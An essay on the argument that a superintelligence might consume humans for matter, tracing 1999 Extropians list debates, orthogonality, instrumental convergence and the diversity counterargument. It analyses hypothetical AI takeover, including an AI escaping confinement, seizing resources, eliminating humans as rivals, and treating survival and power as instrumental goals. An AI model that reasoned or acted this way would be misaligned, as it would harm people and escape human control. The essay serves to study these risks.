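# Would a superintelligence use human beings as raw material? The resource argument and the argument from diversity of minds

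## What is the claim that a superintelligence would use people as raw material?

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Writers on artificial intelligence have argued since the 1990s that such a mind, if it cared only about some goal of its own, might take apart human beings or their planet without any ill will. Matter and energy are useful for almost any goal, and people are made of matter and live on a planet that contains much more of it. Others have answered that people are unique informational structures, so an intelligent being would gain more from keeping them than from consuming them.

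Subscribers to the Extropians mailing list debated the two positions in July 1999. The Extropy Institute had run the list since 1991 or 1992, as its president, Max More, recalled. The Observer (1995) described the group behind it as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians who wanted to go beyond the limits of biology. Several subscribers later became well known for their work on the future of AI, and a public web archive begun in summer 1996 (More 1996) preserves much of what they wrote.

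Most readers now meet the idea in a later sentence by one of those subscribers, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, a chapter of the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". People usually quote the line alone, but in the chapter it ends a passage about an AI that already has molecular nanotechnology, the ability to build things atom by atom, and could therefore rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. Yudkowsky argues that this would be fatal unless the AI considered what would happen to existing patterns such as living things and people. The line therefore assumes that the AI has the power to rearrange matter in this way and is indifferent to what happens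 to people.

### Minds, goals and matter

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including wisdom and social skills. A machine would qualify if it beat the best chemists at chemistry, the best diplomats at negotiation, and so on across the professions. A chess program does not qualify, and neither does the scientific community, which is not a single intellect and, as Bostrom points out, cannot hold a conversation in real time. He left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious, and the resource argument does not require it to be. Posts from the 1990s often shorten the word to "SI" or speak of a "Power".

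A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve a final goal. (Writers on the list called these "supergoals" and "subgoals".) For someone who loves a particular opera, hearing it is a final goal and buying the train ticket to the city is an instrumental one. A machine "wants" an outcome in the sense that it picks its actions by how far it expects them to bring that outcome about, which need not involve any feeling.

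The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gives the example of a superintelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and an agent could use that skill to count sand. He argues that great intelligence would not guarantee that a system discovers moral truths and is moved by them. Even if moral facts motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a system might plan impeccably and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

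Bostrom's thesis concerns what is possible, not how easily anyone could build an agent with a given goal, though he thinks a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to install than a humanlike set of values. Stuart Armstrong, then his colleague at Oxford, defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe, both as impractical theoretical constructions and as physically possible machines.

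Computronium is matter rearranged to do as much computation as physics allows, such as an asteroid rebuilt atom by atom into one solid processor. The word predates the dispute and had a more modest meaning at first. Wiktionary's *computronium* entry quotes a 1990 *Science News* article in which the researcher Tommaso Toffoli applied it to the CAM-8, a real machine that could imitate many materials. The meaning became more ambitious on the list, where Bradbury (2002), in a post titled *Computronium*, compared a loose definition (matter that supports computation, especially with high efficiency) with Yudkowsky's stricter one, which requires the matter to be a "maximally efficient computer". Robert Bradbury, who had proposed wrapping a star in nested shells of computers, doubted that one arrangement would be best for everything. He expected the hardware to be rebuilt for each new problem, within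 limits set by scarce elements and by energy. Either way, computronium widens the range of goals that human atoms could serve, because an agent that wants to calculate has a use for nearly any material, not just a particular one such as the iron in paperclips.

Uploading means copying a brain's structure into a computer so that the mind runs there. The economist Robin Hanson described the procedure in the magazine Extropy (1994). Researchers would first learn how small units of the brain, such as cells or synapses, change state as they interact. They would then take apart a particular brain, record each unit's state and connections, and run the resulting model on a computer. Nobody would need to understand how the brain as a whole produces thought, just as a programmer can move software to a new machine without knowing why it works. A novelist's upload could go on writing novels, and its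 owner could store backups or make copies. Hanson granted that some people would doubt that the upload felt anything. Uploading bears on the dispute because it would separate a person's structure from the atoms that carry it, and an agent that valued the structure might still want the atoms.

### The resource argument

With these terms in hand, the resource argument has five premises.

1. The agent has a final goal that gives people no weight.
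2. More matter and energy would serve that goal.
3. People, or the things they live on, are among the matter and energy within the agent's reach.
4. People cannot stop it.
5. Nothing about people is worth more to the agent left as it is than put to another use.

If all five are true, the agent puts people, or whatever keeps them alive, to another use.

Premise 1 restricts the argument to some superintelligences, excluding any that wanted human beings to flourish. According to the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence could be indifferent to human beings. How probable that is depends on what people build and how well they build it. When Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan, a sceptic of the argument, to say which step he denied, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but complained that the rest of the orthogonality claim was too full of jargon for him to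 judge.

Premise 2 rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals share some instrumental goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources. Bostrom thinks even a modest final goal can lead an agent to use a lot of resources. His example is an agent whose final goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use further resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each new check adds less than the one before, but the agent keeps checking if it loses nothing by using resources and no other action has a higher expected value. The example depends heavily on those two conditions, and researchers have since proved theorems about when agents do and do not seek resources.

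What a machine can reach depends on its technology as well as on distance, so premise 3 is less trivial than it looks for a machine that starts out on Earth. Bostrom allows that an agent without an efficient way to convert generic matter into something useful may not find the conversion worthwhile.

In support of premise 4, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave an early argument that people could not keep such a mind confined. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He says the prisoner would surely find a way out over some years of the prisoner's own time. Vinge also reports that the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler disagreed, and thought people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Premise 4 is an uncertain empirical claim, and people who work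 on containing AI are working on the assumption that it is false.

The remaining premise, premise 5, is a comparison. In the exchange with Caplan, Yudkowsky said that leaving you alive has an opportunity cost, namely the paperclips that your atoms could have become. That cost has to be weighed against the benefit of leaving you alone, and the balance can shift. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only goal is to calculate more decimals of pi. It may work peacefully with people as long as cooperation yields the most decimals, then attack them when it expects to get more decimals by destroying them. Premise 5 could therefore be false of an agent at first and become true of it years later.

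The diversity argument attacks this premise. Someone who makes that argument can accept that a superintelligence would be indifferent, seek resources and be impossible to stop, and still argue that it wouldn't consume people because they would be worth more to it left as they are.

### Bodies, habitat and threat

Such an agent could kill people in three ways, which discussions often conflate. It could use their bodies, which is the literal sense of the remark about atoms. It could use their habitat, by dismantling the planet, collecting the sunlight that now reaches it, or running so much machinery on its surface that the waste heat makes it unlivable. Or it could kill them because they might interfere with its plans or build a rival superintelligence with a different goal.

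The phrase "raw material" covers the use of people's bodies and habitat, but not their removal as a threat, since an agent would have that motive even if people consisted of nothing it could use. Bostrom distinguishes the two motives in a footnote, writing that human beings "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources". The motives also call for different replies. The abundance of matter elsewhere in the solar system may weaken the case for using people, but not the case for removing those the agent regards as dangerous. The motives probably peak at different times, too. People threaten an agent most while they can still switch it off, whereas premise 4 describes a stage at which they no longer can.

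The loss of human habitat is a much greater danger than the use of human bodies as raw material. All living people together make up roughly one part in ten trillion of the Earth's mass, so an agent that wanted matter would be unlikely to start with them. But people need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures, and an agent could take any of these away in the course of a large project without touching a human body.

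Bradbury (1999) made much the same point in the July exchange. He agreed that human atoms could do more if rearranged, but thought that a mind which had already harnessed the sun's output would gain too little from "re-engineering humans" to bother. He wrote that the Earth was far more likely to be destroyed because it blocked the lasers carrying messages between parts of the machine, in which case its inhabitants would be destroyed with it. He guessed that sending the beams around the Earth would take so little effort that the machine would spare it, though he said he could not promise this.

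The distinction also changes what the diversity argument has to show. If only bodies were at stake, the value of people would have to outweigh that of some 500 million tonnes of matter, mostly water. But habitat is also at stake, so the value of people has to outweigh the far greater value of whatever the agent could do with the planet and its sunlight, or at least with as much of them as people need.

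### The diversity argument

According to the diversity argument, each person is a unique informational structure, produced by a history that nobody can repeat. A superintelligence that took people apart for their matter would destroy something rare to get something common, so it has reason to preserve them.

Different defenders give different reasons. One is that people are worth studying because they contain information, about themselves or about how minds and societies work, that the agent could use. Bostrom gives this some support by listing information among the things that most agents would value as a means. He adds that, in the standard formal model, information that will never affect any decision is worth nothing to the agent, so the defender needs to say which of the agent's decisions would go better for knowing about us. It is also unclear whether the agent would need living people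 for this or only a good enough record of them.

In another version, people are useful as partners because minds unlike the agent's own might notice what it overlooks or have something to trade. Hanson's article offers slight support for this. He suggested that if one upload could fill a whole profession with copies of itself, the copies might do worse in creative trades because they would all think alike. But those copies would be competing with minds of about their own ability. The agent would surpass people at practically everything, and could perhaps design different minds for itself if it wanted them.

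The remaining version holds that a variety of minds is valuable in itself, whether or not it is useful to anyone. Many people find this the most attractive of the three versions, but it is the weakest against an indifferent agent. In the study and partnership versions, variety would help the agent achieve whatever goal it already has, such as counting sand. Value in itself would affect what the agent does only if the agent already had the variety of minds among its final goals, which would make premise 1 false, or if any sufficiently intelligent mind must come to care about it, which would make the orthogonality thesis wrong.

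## How did writers in the late 1990s argue that it would?

Three years before the debate of July 1999, Dan Clemmensen, a regular contributor to the Extropians list, was describing superintelligences that consume the solar system, though not as a warning. In a short paper, *Paths to the Singularity* (1996), he predicted that a person working closely with networked software would soon form an entity slightly better at technical invention than any human being. (List members used "Singularity" to mean the burst of progress that would follow.) The entity would rewrite its own software, spread to the computers of the internet within hours, buy control of suitable manufacturers and use them to build better machines. Clemmensen thought even a planner of human ability could finish that last stage in three weeks. After that, only the laws of physics would limit what the entity could do.

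### The Sun as a computer

Clemmensen suggested that if the entity wanted as much computing power as possible, it might turn the Sun into a neutron star and compute with that. Signals inside a computer cannot travel faster than light, so they take less time to move between the parts of a denser machine. Light takes between four and five seconds to cross the Sun, but less than a ten-thousandth of a second to cross a neutron star of the same mass. In 1996 he estimated that the neutron star would compute a million to a billion times faster. In a post of August 1997, he lowered this to thousands to millions of times. The shorter distances alone would give a factor of roughly 60,000, which fits the later estimate. The earlier estimate also relied on his guess that parts made of neutrons would themselves be faster, and nobody has shown how to make a working part out of neutrons.

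The argument works without neutron stars, as long as an agent gains by computing more and can compute more with more matter. Clemmensen expected mass to be the limiting resource for whatever succeeded humanity, and the Sun holds nearly all the mass in the solar system. An agent that took the Sun's mass would kill everyone on Earth. By April 1998 Clemmensen had extended the project to all the available mass in the solar system, and he said this would probably be bad for anybody else still around.

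He still wanted to bring about superintelligence sooner. In the 1996 paper he granted that it might end all human life, but argued that worrying about this was pointless. Delay would probably achieve nothing if the entity turned out bad, and people it could have saved would die waiting if it turned out good. He argued that deliberately trying to build a good one would also fail, because either another group would build one first or the builders' efforts would not affect how it turned out. Much of his case depends on the claim that builders' efforts would make no difference, for which he gave no real argument. If builders can influence what a superintelligence wants, a delay spent learning how to do so could do far more good than harm.

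### Hanson's objection

In September 1996 Clemmensen used the same picture to explain why we see no sign of alien superintelligences. Perhaps a single one takes over each star system, uses up everything there and sends nothing further. A probe to another star takes mass that the superintelligence could be computing with now, and a mind that thinks so fast would have to wait an enormous number of computing steps for the probe's return. Clemmensen suggested that all superintelligences might therefore conclude that star travel is not worthwhile.

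Hanson objected to the discount rate that this assumes, which is the rate at which an agent values a benefit less because it comes later. He saw no reason why the speed of an agent's hardware should determine how patient it is. To explain an empty sky, Clemmensen needed a process that would make every superintelligence give almost no weight to long-term returns. The process that Hanson could name, evolutionary selection, seems to favour the opposite preference, because once growth at home has stopped, the agents that care about the distant future go on to colonise other stars and outnumber the rest.

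Clemmensen answered that a probe could bring back only mass or information, and that the agent could use the probe's mass to compute the information at home long before the probe would have returned. Hanson pointed out that some information cannot come from computing alone, because the computer lacks the necessary inputs. He added that a proof that every computer has some minimum discount rate would be well worth publishing, but that Clemmensen was a long way from having one.

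In a message that Clemmensen quoted in his reply, Bostrom worked out what the scenario would require. Suppose the agent wants to maximise the valuable computation it does over its whole life. Sending out a probe would use a tiny part of its mass, and the gains might begin after a thousand years and last for billions. The agent would do better to stay at home only if losing that mass drastically cut its computing power, while gaining a whole new star system added almost nothing. That would be unlikely if the agent could split its work among machines running in parallel. Clemmensen then said that he did not really believe in the scenario and had offered it only as an example.

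Hanson won this exchange, but his objection gives people living near a new superintelligence no reason to feel safer. It removes a reason to think the agent would stop at the edge of the solar system. A patient agent still has a use for the matter around it, and needs some of that matter to build its probes.

Hanson also doubted that a superintelligence would improve itself quickly. Clemmensen expected it to because people already understand how to design computers, so a superintelligence would understand how to redesign itself. Hanson compared this with the world economy, whose basic workings people also understand. They can improve it, but good changes are hard to find and each usually helps only a little. If minds are like that, a superintelligence would take much longer than Clemmensen's three weeks to outgrow human control, and people would have more time to stop it.

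### Seven possible motives

Clemmensen was cautious about the scenarios he advocated. In July 1998 Hanson challenged him for saying that nobody could assign probabilities to what a superintelligence would do. Clemmensen conceded that anyone could pick a number, but said he knew no reasonable way to defend one. He listed some possible motives for a superintelligence and an action that might follow from each.

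| Possible motive | Possible action |
|---|---|
| To maximise its intelligence quickly | Rebuild the mass of the solar system into a computer |
| To maximise intellectual diversity | Upload everybody by force and breed new variants from the copies |
| To maximise its power in the long term | Send self-copying probes in all directions |
| To die | End itself |
| To act on a belief that superintelligences are bad | End itself and humanity |
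| To see the end of the universe as soon as possible | Accelerate, perhaps with all the mass of the solar system, so that less time passes for it |
| To keep humanity as it is, having decided that it is wonderful | Hide, and suppress all other superintelligences and research leading to them |

Clemmensen could not say how likely each motive was, or how likely each action was given the motive, and he wondered whether human ideas of motive and action would apply to such a mind at all. In his entry on diversity, which matters for the later debate, a superintelligence that prized variety among minds would still take people's minds out of their bodies without asking and experiment on the copies.

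Hanson thought this was too pessimistic about prediction. He argued that people who understand banking or art already know things that would help them forecast the banking and art of a later age, and that their insight improves gradually, with no point beyond which they know nothing. Clemmensen replied that Hanson's own predictions rested on reasonable but unsupported assumptions, chiefly that a superintelligence would want to expand and that there would be more than one.

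Even so, Clemmensen's list suggests a partial answer to his own scepticism. Becoming more intelligent, gaining power and hurrying towards the end of the universe are very different aims, but an agent would need a great deal of matter or energy for any of them. It might therefore be possible to predict some of what a superintelligence would do without knowing its final goal.

### Competition and control

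A subscriber using the name den Otter was much more confident about a superintelligence's motives. In a message of 22 July 1999, which Yudkowsky quoted the next day, he attacked Yudkowsky's plan to build a superintelligent AI and hope that it would be benevolent "instead of using our atoms for something more useful". He called the plan suicidally reckless. Yudkowsky published his own well-known sentence about atoms, which expresses much the same thought, nine years later.

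Den Otter argued that people evolved altruism, bonding and honour because each of them is weak and has to cooperate. A superintelligence would be nearly omnipotent and would need nobody, so these traits would be useless to it, and it would either never have them or remove them. It would then have no reason to help human beings, who would be to it roughly what ants are to us. It would have a reason to get rid of them, because they were "annoying microbes which can spawn competition", as Yudkowsky quoted him. A competitor would take resources and might be dangerous, so a rational superintelligence would not stop until it controlled everything.

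Resources are part of this argument, but the main worry is that people who have built one superintelligence can build a rival to it. Den Otter was describing a superintelligence that would remove people because they are a threat, more than one that would use them as raw material.

The argument also assumes that the agent gains nothing from others. Max More thought that even superintelligent beings would benefit from cooperation and exchange. Den Otter could not imagine why a mind that could expand itself at will would need peers. He argued that if it met an obstacle, it could make more computing modules or try new ways of thinking, and if it wanted company, it could create another mind. Yudkowsky agreed with him on this point, though he opposed him on nearly everything else in the thread.

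On 1 August den Otter argued more generally that a minimum of selfishness is necessary because survival is the prerequisite for everything else. When Yudkowsky objected that seeking power makes sense only as a step towards some greater goal, den Otter replied that survival was the greater goal. He then corrected himself, saying that survival was strictly speaking an "auxiliary goal" that an agent must always include. He added knowledge and influence as further auxiliary goals, serving the final goal of the highest possible pleasure. He considered that the most sensible final goal because all the options were arbitrary.

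### Uploading everyone at once

Den Otter concluded that if superintelligences are bound to be selfish, the safest course is to become one. He wanted a group of people to develop uploading and, once it worked, to all upload at the same moment so that nobody got ahead of the others. The size of the group hardly mattered to him, and he mentioned 600 or 6,000 people. The group would first upload animals, then human volunteers who did not grasp what uploading could do for them. He rejected any procedure that scanned a brain and made a copy, because he wanted to live through the change himself.

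The uploads would watch one another while they increased their intelligence, perhaps with help from non-conscious machines. Den Otter admitted that each upload would sooner or later look out only for himself, but thought several superintelligences of equal strength would probably compromise rather than fight. He put the chance of survival at better than 10% for humanity in general and up to 50% for those who took part. People outside the project would benefit if the uploads kept their personalities, since the altruists among them would protect ordinary humans. If the uploads changed beyond recognition, everyone else would be no worse off than with an AI.

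Den Otter himself, though, held that a rational mind gives up its altruism as soon as it can. Yudkowsky replied that uploaded humans would do the same. If everyone who becomes superintelligent ends up selfish, he argued, the change will probably be so deep that it hardly matters who the resulting mind used to be.

The two also disagreed about timing. Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology in 2015, superhuman AI in 2020, the first uploads in 2040 and uploading for the average person by 2060. On those dates, den Otter would have to prevent a nanotechnological war for 45 years and hold back AI for 40 to let everybody upload together. Den Otter answered that only the first wave mattered, which reduced the delays to 25 and 20 years. Yudkowsky gave him at most a 1% chance of being in that wave, and gave an AI an "extremely pessimistic" 10% chance of being benevolent. He concluded that working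 on AI was ten times better. He was in a hurry largely because he feared that nanotechnology would destroy the world before anyone built an AI. Molecular nanotechnology did not arrive in 2015, which weakens that part of his case for speed.

### Survival as a means

In his fullest reply to den Otter, also dated 1 August, Yudkowsky restated den Otter's claim as a general formula, that survival is a subgoal of every goal, and gave a counterexample. An agent that wants to maximise the sum of human pleasure might do best to die in a raid on the headquarters of people who oppose pleasure machines. Since the agent's death would serve its goal, survival cannot be a subgoal of every goal. Den Otter had shown only that it is an "interim subgoal of most goals".

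According to Yudkowsky, den Otter went from treating survival as a subgoal of most goals to treating it as a subgoal of all goals, and then as an end in itself. He finally called it the only possible end and everything else irrational, though none of these steps follows from the one before.

Yudkowsky also argued that survival does not always require selfishness. He imagined a gunman who watches a scan of your brain and will shoot unless you suppress every selfish impulse. More seriously, he argued that an agent that wants power as a means need not hold the power itself, as long as some entity with the same goal does. He said he would not mind if an AI killed him, provided it could serve his final goals better than he could and no longer needed him, because his survival would then have lost its value as a means.

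He raised a similar objection to pleasure as a final goal. He saw happiness as a signal that a goal has been achieved. An agent that makes the signal its goal might turn the signal up and believe itself infinitely happy without having achieved anything.

Yudkowsky came very close to instrumental convergence as later writers have stated it. He separated what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means, and he agreed that survival, knowledge and power are useful means to most ends. He also allowed for exceptions, which den Otter had not. But he used this analysis to show that superintelligences need not be selfish, and he did not ask what an unselfish one might do with the Earth.

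His correction of den Otter gives little reason to think people would be safe. An agent that wants resources only as a means will still take them, whether or not it cares about its own survival. But the correction does show that the outcome depends on the final goal. A superintelligence whose final goal was human welfare would also seek power, and would use it to help people. Den Otter had ruled this out because he thought any rational mind would discard its concern for others.

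### Yudkowsky's position in 1999

At this point Yudkowsky did not think anyone had to give a superintelligence the right final goal. He argued that a system with no initial goals will still make choices if it assumes only that some choices are better than others. He called altruism, by which he meant acting on what is true and right, the default state of intelligence. He regarded selfishness as more complicated and thought someone would have to add it. This view conflicts with the orthogonality thesis.

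He expected people to be "bugs" to a superintelligence, and put the probability that it would be benevolent at 50%. His estimate was 10% on some days and 70% on others, so he called it a coin-flip. Even at 10%, he thought AI was humanity's best chance. But he had openly declared that his first allegiance was not to humanity but to "that-which-is-right", which he did not specify. He left it to the first superintelligences to decide whether to replace people or upload them. He would have opposed anyone who tried to program an AI to cause human extinction, and equally anyone who tried to program it to ensure human survival no matter what.

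### Why has nothing eaten the Earth?

Yudkowsky was uncertain partly because no account of what superintelligences want seemed to him to fit what we see. If these "Powers" are hungry, he asked, why haven't they been expanding at the speed of light since the first intelligent race appeared, and why haven't they eaten the Earth already? If they are kind, why do they send no robots to help? He was 95% certain that humanity was not the first intelligent race, partly because some visible galaxies are much older than ours. Den Otter suggested that we might be the first.

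The puzzle is a real objection to the resource argument only if superintelligences have arisen near enough and early enough to have reached us. Suppose that N of them have, and that each independently had a probability h of consuming everything in its path. The chance that all of them left us alone is (1 − h)^N. With ten of them and h at one half, that is about one in a thousand, so the Earth's survival would be strong evidence that superintelligences seldom consume everything in their path. If N is zero, the Earth survives whatever h is. We therefore cannot tell from the Earth's survival alone whether superintelligences are restrained or nobody has built any.

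Earth's survival is also weak evidence that planet-consuming superintelligences are rare, because however common they are, only people on a planet that has not been consumed can ask the question. Distant galaxies are better evidence, because we might see whether something had rebuilt them. But if an expansion travels at almost the speed of light, its light reaches us only shortly before it does, so we should not expect to see many of the fastest expansions before they arrive.

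To explain the silence, restraint would also have to be almost universal, because one exception could be enough to fill a galaxy. Hanson had made this point in the 1996 exchange, using his term "Great Filter" for whatever prevents ordinary matter from giving rise to civilisations that spread visibly through space. He wrote that if only one star system in ten cared about seeing the distant universe up close, there would still be a filter of ten to the twentieth power to explain. Den Otter's answer is simpler and needs no such agreement among alien minds. But if superintelligences are absent because nobody has built one, we can't infer anything from their absence about how ours would behave.

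By 1 August, Yudkowsky had rejected nearly every explanation he could think of except that reality is a computer simulation, and he did not believe that either. He said he had given up and did not know the answer.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky later rejected the whole position, and in 2008 he published a series of essays on how he had come to hold it. One of them, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructs the argument he had accepted since 1997. If life has no meaning, every outcome has a value of zero, so that possibility can't affect any decision about what to do. We may therefore act as if life has a meaning, and since people have failed to find it, we should build a superintelligence to find it for us. Anyone who objects that the machine would wipe out humanity must think either that this would be right, and so should happen, or that nothing is right, and so there is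 no ground for objecting. Yudkowsky came to see the main flaw as his unstated assumption that whatever would compel any possible mind to act is the same thing that human beings mean by "right".

Yudkowsky's first doubt came in 2000, as he recalls in *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), when he realized that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. Brian Atkins, who was funding Yudkowsky's institute, was presumably one of them, and Yudkowsky did not want to take his money for a project he would regret supporting. He began to work out a fallback morality that programmers could write into an AI. This led to *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a long technical document on how to design a benevolent machine. At first he treated the design as insurance in case his original argument was wrong, without admitting that it was.

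Yudkowsky broke with his earlier view while writing a science-fiction story in which a physical effect forced certain outcomes to happen without any mind intending them. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he explains that he compared this effect with human intelligence and natural selection and saw that all three were optimisation processes, meaning that they steer the future into a narrow range of possibilities. A machine that did this would need a model of which actions lead to which outcomes and a function that ranks the outcomes. The function need not rank good outcomes highest, so with a suitable function the machine would steer the future anywhere, including towards a universe full of paperclips.

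Yudkowsky says he is unsure of the order of these events, and even of the years. A reader's comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), his essay about what he did next, quotes him as dating the realisation to "late 2002". *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) shows that he had made the change by May 2004. In it he apologises for still using the word "superintelligence" and says that "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate.

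Once he saw AI in this way, he concluded that the goal system he had designed in 1997 would certainly have wiped out the human species, and for no purpose. It would have converted everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. His reply to den Otter helps to explain why. Knowledge, power and survival are means, and they have no point without a final goal. A machine that began without a final goal, and never found the universal "right" it was meant to discover, could go on collecting means indefinitely.

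## How did the diversity argument of July 1999 go, and how was it answered?

Paul Hughes, who put the diversity argument to the Extropians list in July 1999, distrusted superintelligent machines. In *IA vs. AI*, posted on 23 July, Hughes (1999) endorsed den Otter's warning about atoms and said he had long been promoting "IA instead of AI", where IA is intelligence amplification, the improvement of human minds by technology. He complained that this issue had alienated him from the official Extropian movement more than any other, and he thought many AI researchers did not have people's best interests in mind. Three days later he asked Yudkowsky why super-AIs were likely to be benevolent, and said he would remain unconvinced until he had an answer.

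By 30 July he had also asked why anyone would "waste the benefits of diversity and *unique* informational structures (us)" just to get more raw materials for computronium. Eugene Leitl answered that, if properly rearranged, "the atoms of your body could crank a lot more of diversity", and much faster. He called this the rational agenda, "in case the entity which devours you happens to be rational".

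Both messages survive as quotations in a reply that Bradbury posted on 30 July. The originals have not been found. Hughes begins by agreeing with someone whom the quotation does not name.

Without that context it is hard to tell what he meant, because his question doesn't say who would be wasteful. He may have meant that a superintelligence would be foolish to consume people. Given how little he trusted AI, he may equally have meant that people would be foolish to build something that would consume them. Leitl answered the first meaning, which bears on how a superintelligence would behave.

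### The two arguments step by step

Hughes wrote a single sentence, so a full version of his argument has to supply some steps.

1. Each person is a unique informational structure, and a variety of such structures brings benefits.
2. Turning people into computronium would destroy those structures.
3. In exchange, the superintelligence would get only a little more raw material.
4. The superintelligence cares more about the benefits of variety than about that extra material.

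It therefore has reason to leave people as they are. Leitl's reply, the replacement objection, goes like this.

1. Suppose the superintelligence does want diversity.
2. The atoms of a human body now produce diversity at a certain rate.
3. The same atoms, properly rearranged, would produce it much faster.
4. A rational agent chooses whatever yields more of what it wants.

Leitl accepts that diversity is valuable, as Hughes had argued, but concludes that a rational superintelligence that wants diversity would take people apart and rearrange their bodies. This reply is more awkward for Hughes than anything den Otter had offered. Den Otter's superintelligence gets rid of people because it cares only about itself, whereas Leitl's would do so because it values the diversity Hughes wanted to protect.

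The two men were talking about different quantities, though. Hughes had in mind a stock, the variety that already exists in people, and Leitl a flow, the variety that atoms could produce from now on. Suppose the variety in a living person is worth L to the agent, and the person goes on producing h more each year. The person's atoms would produce c each year if rearranged, and rearranging them costs k. Over T years the agent gains by rearranging them if

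(c − h) × T > L + k.

Leitl claims that c is much larger than h. If he is right, the left side grows every year while the right side stays fixed, so a sufficiently patient agent rearranges the person for any finite L. Suppose, using invented figures, that L equals a thousand years of the person's output, that the rearranged atoms produce a hundred times as much as the person does, and that the conversion uses no resources. The agent then makes up its loss in a little over ten years.

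Hughes could still deny that the two sides can be weighed against each other. If no amount of new variety makes up for the loss of a person whose history nobody can repeat, the inequality does not apply. But he would then need to explain why a superintelligence would see the loss that way, since many agents that like variety would not.

He could also point out that the agent has other atoms. It can rearrange an asteroid, keep the people and have both kinds of diversity. The argument then depends on how much more the agent gains from human atoms, or from the human habitat, after it has used whatever is easier to take. Bradbury made a similar reply when he doubted that humans would be worth re-engineering. He also thought that "nostalgic attachment to Earth" might matter, and that much depended on how many of the minds in the machine were uploaded humans and how many were AIs that had evolved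 by themselves. Nostalgia may be a better reason than diversity for an upload that remembers living here, but an AI with no such memories would not have that reason.

### Diversity in Extropian doctrine

Hughes could expect an appeal to diversity to carry weight on this list. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996), the movement's statement of its values, defined extropy as a measure of "intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity, and growth", and Extropians sought to increase it. Hughes appealed to two of these eight qualities, information and diversity, when he called human beings unique informational structures and spoke of the benefits of diversity.

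Leitl could have cited the same text. In it, More expected posthumans, the much more capable beings whom Extropians hoped to become, to generate more of everything on the list. He also quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that humanity looks like a magnificent beginning but not the final word. The definition doesn't require those who now embody diversity to survive, so anyone who only wants the total to rise should welcome a rearrangement of atoms that raises it.

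The definition of extropy had changed by the time of the dispute. In December 1996, More (1996) explained in *The current definition of "extropy"* that he had removed the word "measure" because it suggested a metric. He described extropy as a metaphor for the kinds of things Extropians valued, and warned against "pseudo-precision". Diversity was still one of them, but Leitl's claim that rearranged atoms would produce "a lot more" of it treats diversity as something one can count.

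Diversity then dropped out of the definition altogether. In October 1998 More (1998), in *Extropian Principles 3.0*, announced a nearly final text of the version that was current in July 1999. In that version More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles*, defined extropy as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. He kept an older passage in which diversity appears as a condition of success: sustained progress and rational decisions require diverse sources of information and differing perspectives. (The older definition outlived the change. The Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ*, from 2003 or later, still lists diversity, although More (2003), in *Principles of Extropy*, does not.)

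The passage that More kept suggests a more practical argument than the old definition does. A superintelligence might keep other minds because it would make worse decisions without them, even if it didn't value variety for its own sake. But the Extropian case for this came from experience with human societies. More wrote that no group of experts can understand and control a society composed of "other individuals like themselves". Experts are no cleverer than the people they try to manage, and there are far fewer of them. A superintelligence would be far cleverer than the people around it, so the claim that it would still need their perspectives requires a separate argument.

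An Extropian could also object to Leitl's rational agenda on grounds unrelated to diversity. In the earlier version, More had declared coercion unacceptable even "for the purported 'good of the whole'". By that standard, it would be wrong to take people apart to increase the world's total diversity. But the rule would protect people only from a superintelligence that had adopted it, and the resource argument concerns one that gives people no weight.

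### Would a superintelligence want other minds?

Hughes did not say what the benefits of diversity were. Others in the thread were arguing about one possible benefit, the cooperation and company of other minds.

Den Otter had claimed that no rational superintelligence would allow competition. On 28 July More replied that by the same reasoning we should keep children ignorant, because educated children will compete with us. Both conclusions assume a zero-sum world, in which some people can become more able only at the expense of those who already were. More thought that if Africa became as rich and educated as Europe, it would add massively to the world's output of ideas and goods. In the same way, a superintelligence that turned people into uploads would have more partners for "productive exchanges". An omnipotent being might have no use for them, but More regarded omnipotence as a fantasy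 best left to religions.

The parties in these examples are, or can become, roughly equal. Whether trade still benefits both sides when one can do everything better is an economic question that needs fuller treatment. But even if More is right, he has given a reason to upload people and make them more capable, not a reason to leave their old bodies alone. More also conceded that some superintelligences might well want to wipe people out, and he agreed with den Otter that it made sense to face them from a position of strength.

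Phil Osborn, another subscriber, argued on 31 July that a superintelligence would need company to stay sane. He thought that conscious intelligence is open-ended and that only constant feedback from the real world keeps it focused. An isolated mind would gradually go mad, or would spend much of its effort on staying sane. It would also enjoy its existence less, because in his view enjoyment comes from finding one's own mind reflected in what one perceives, and only a relationship with another conscious mind provides a true mirror. He compared this to the Hindu idea of a God who gives his creations their independence so that he can perceive himself in them.

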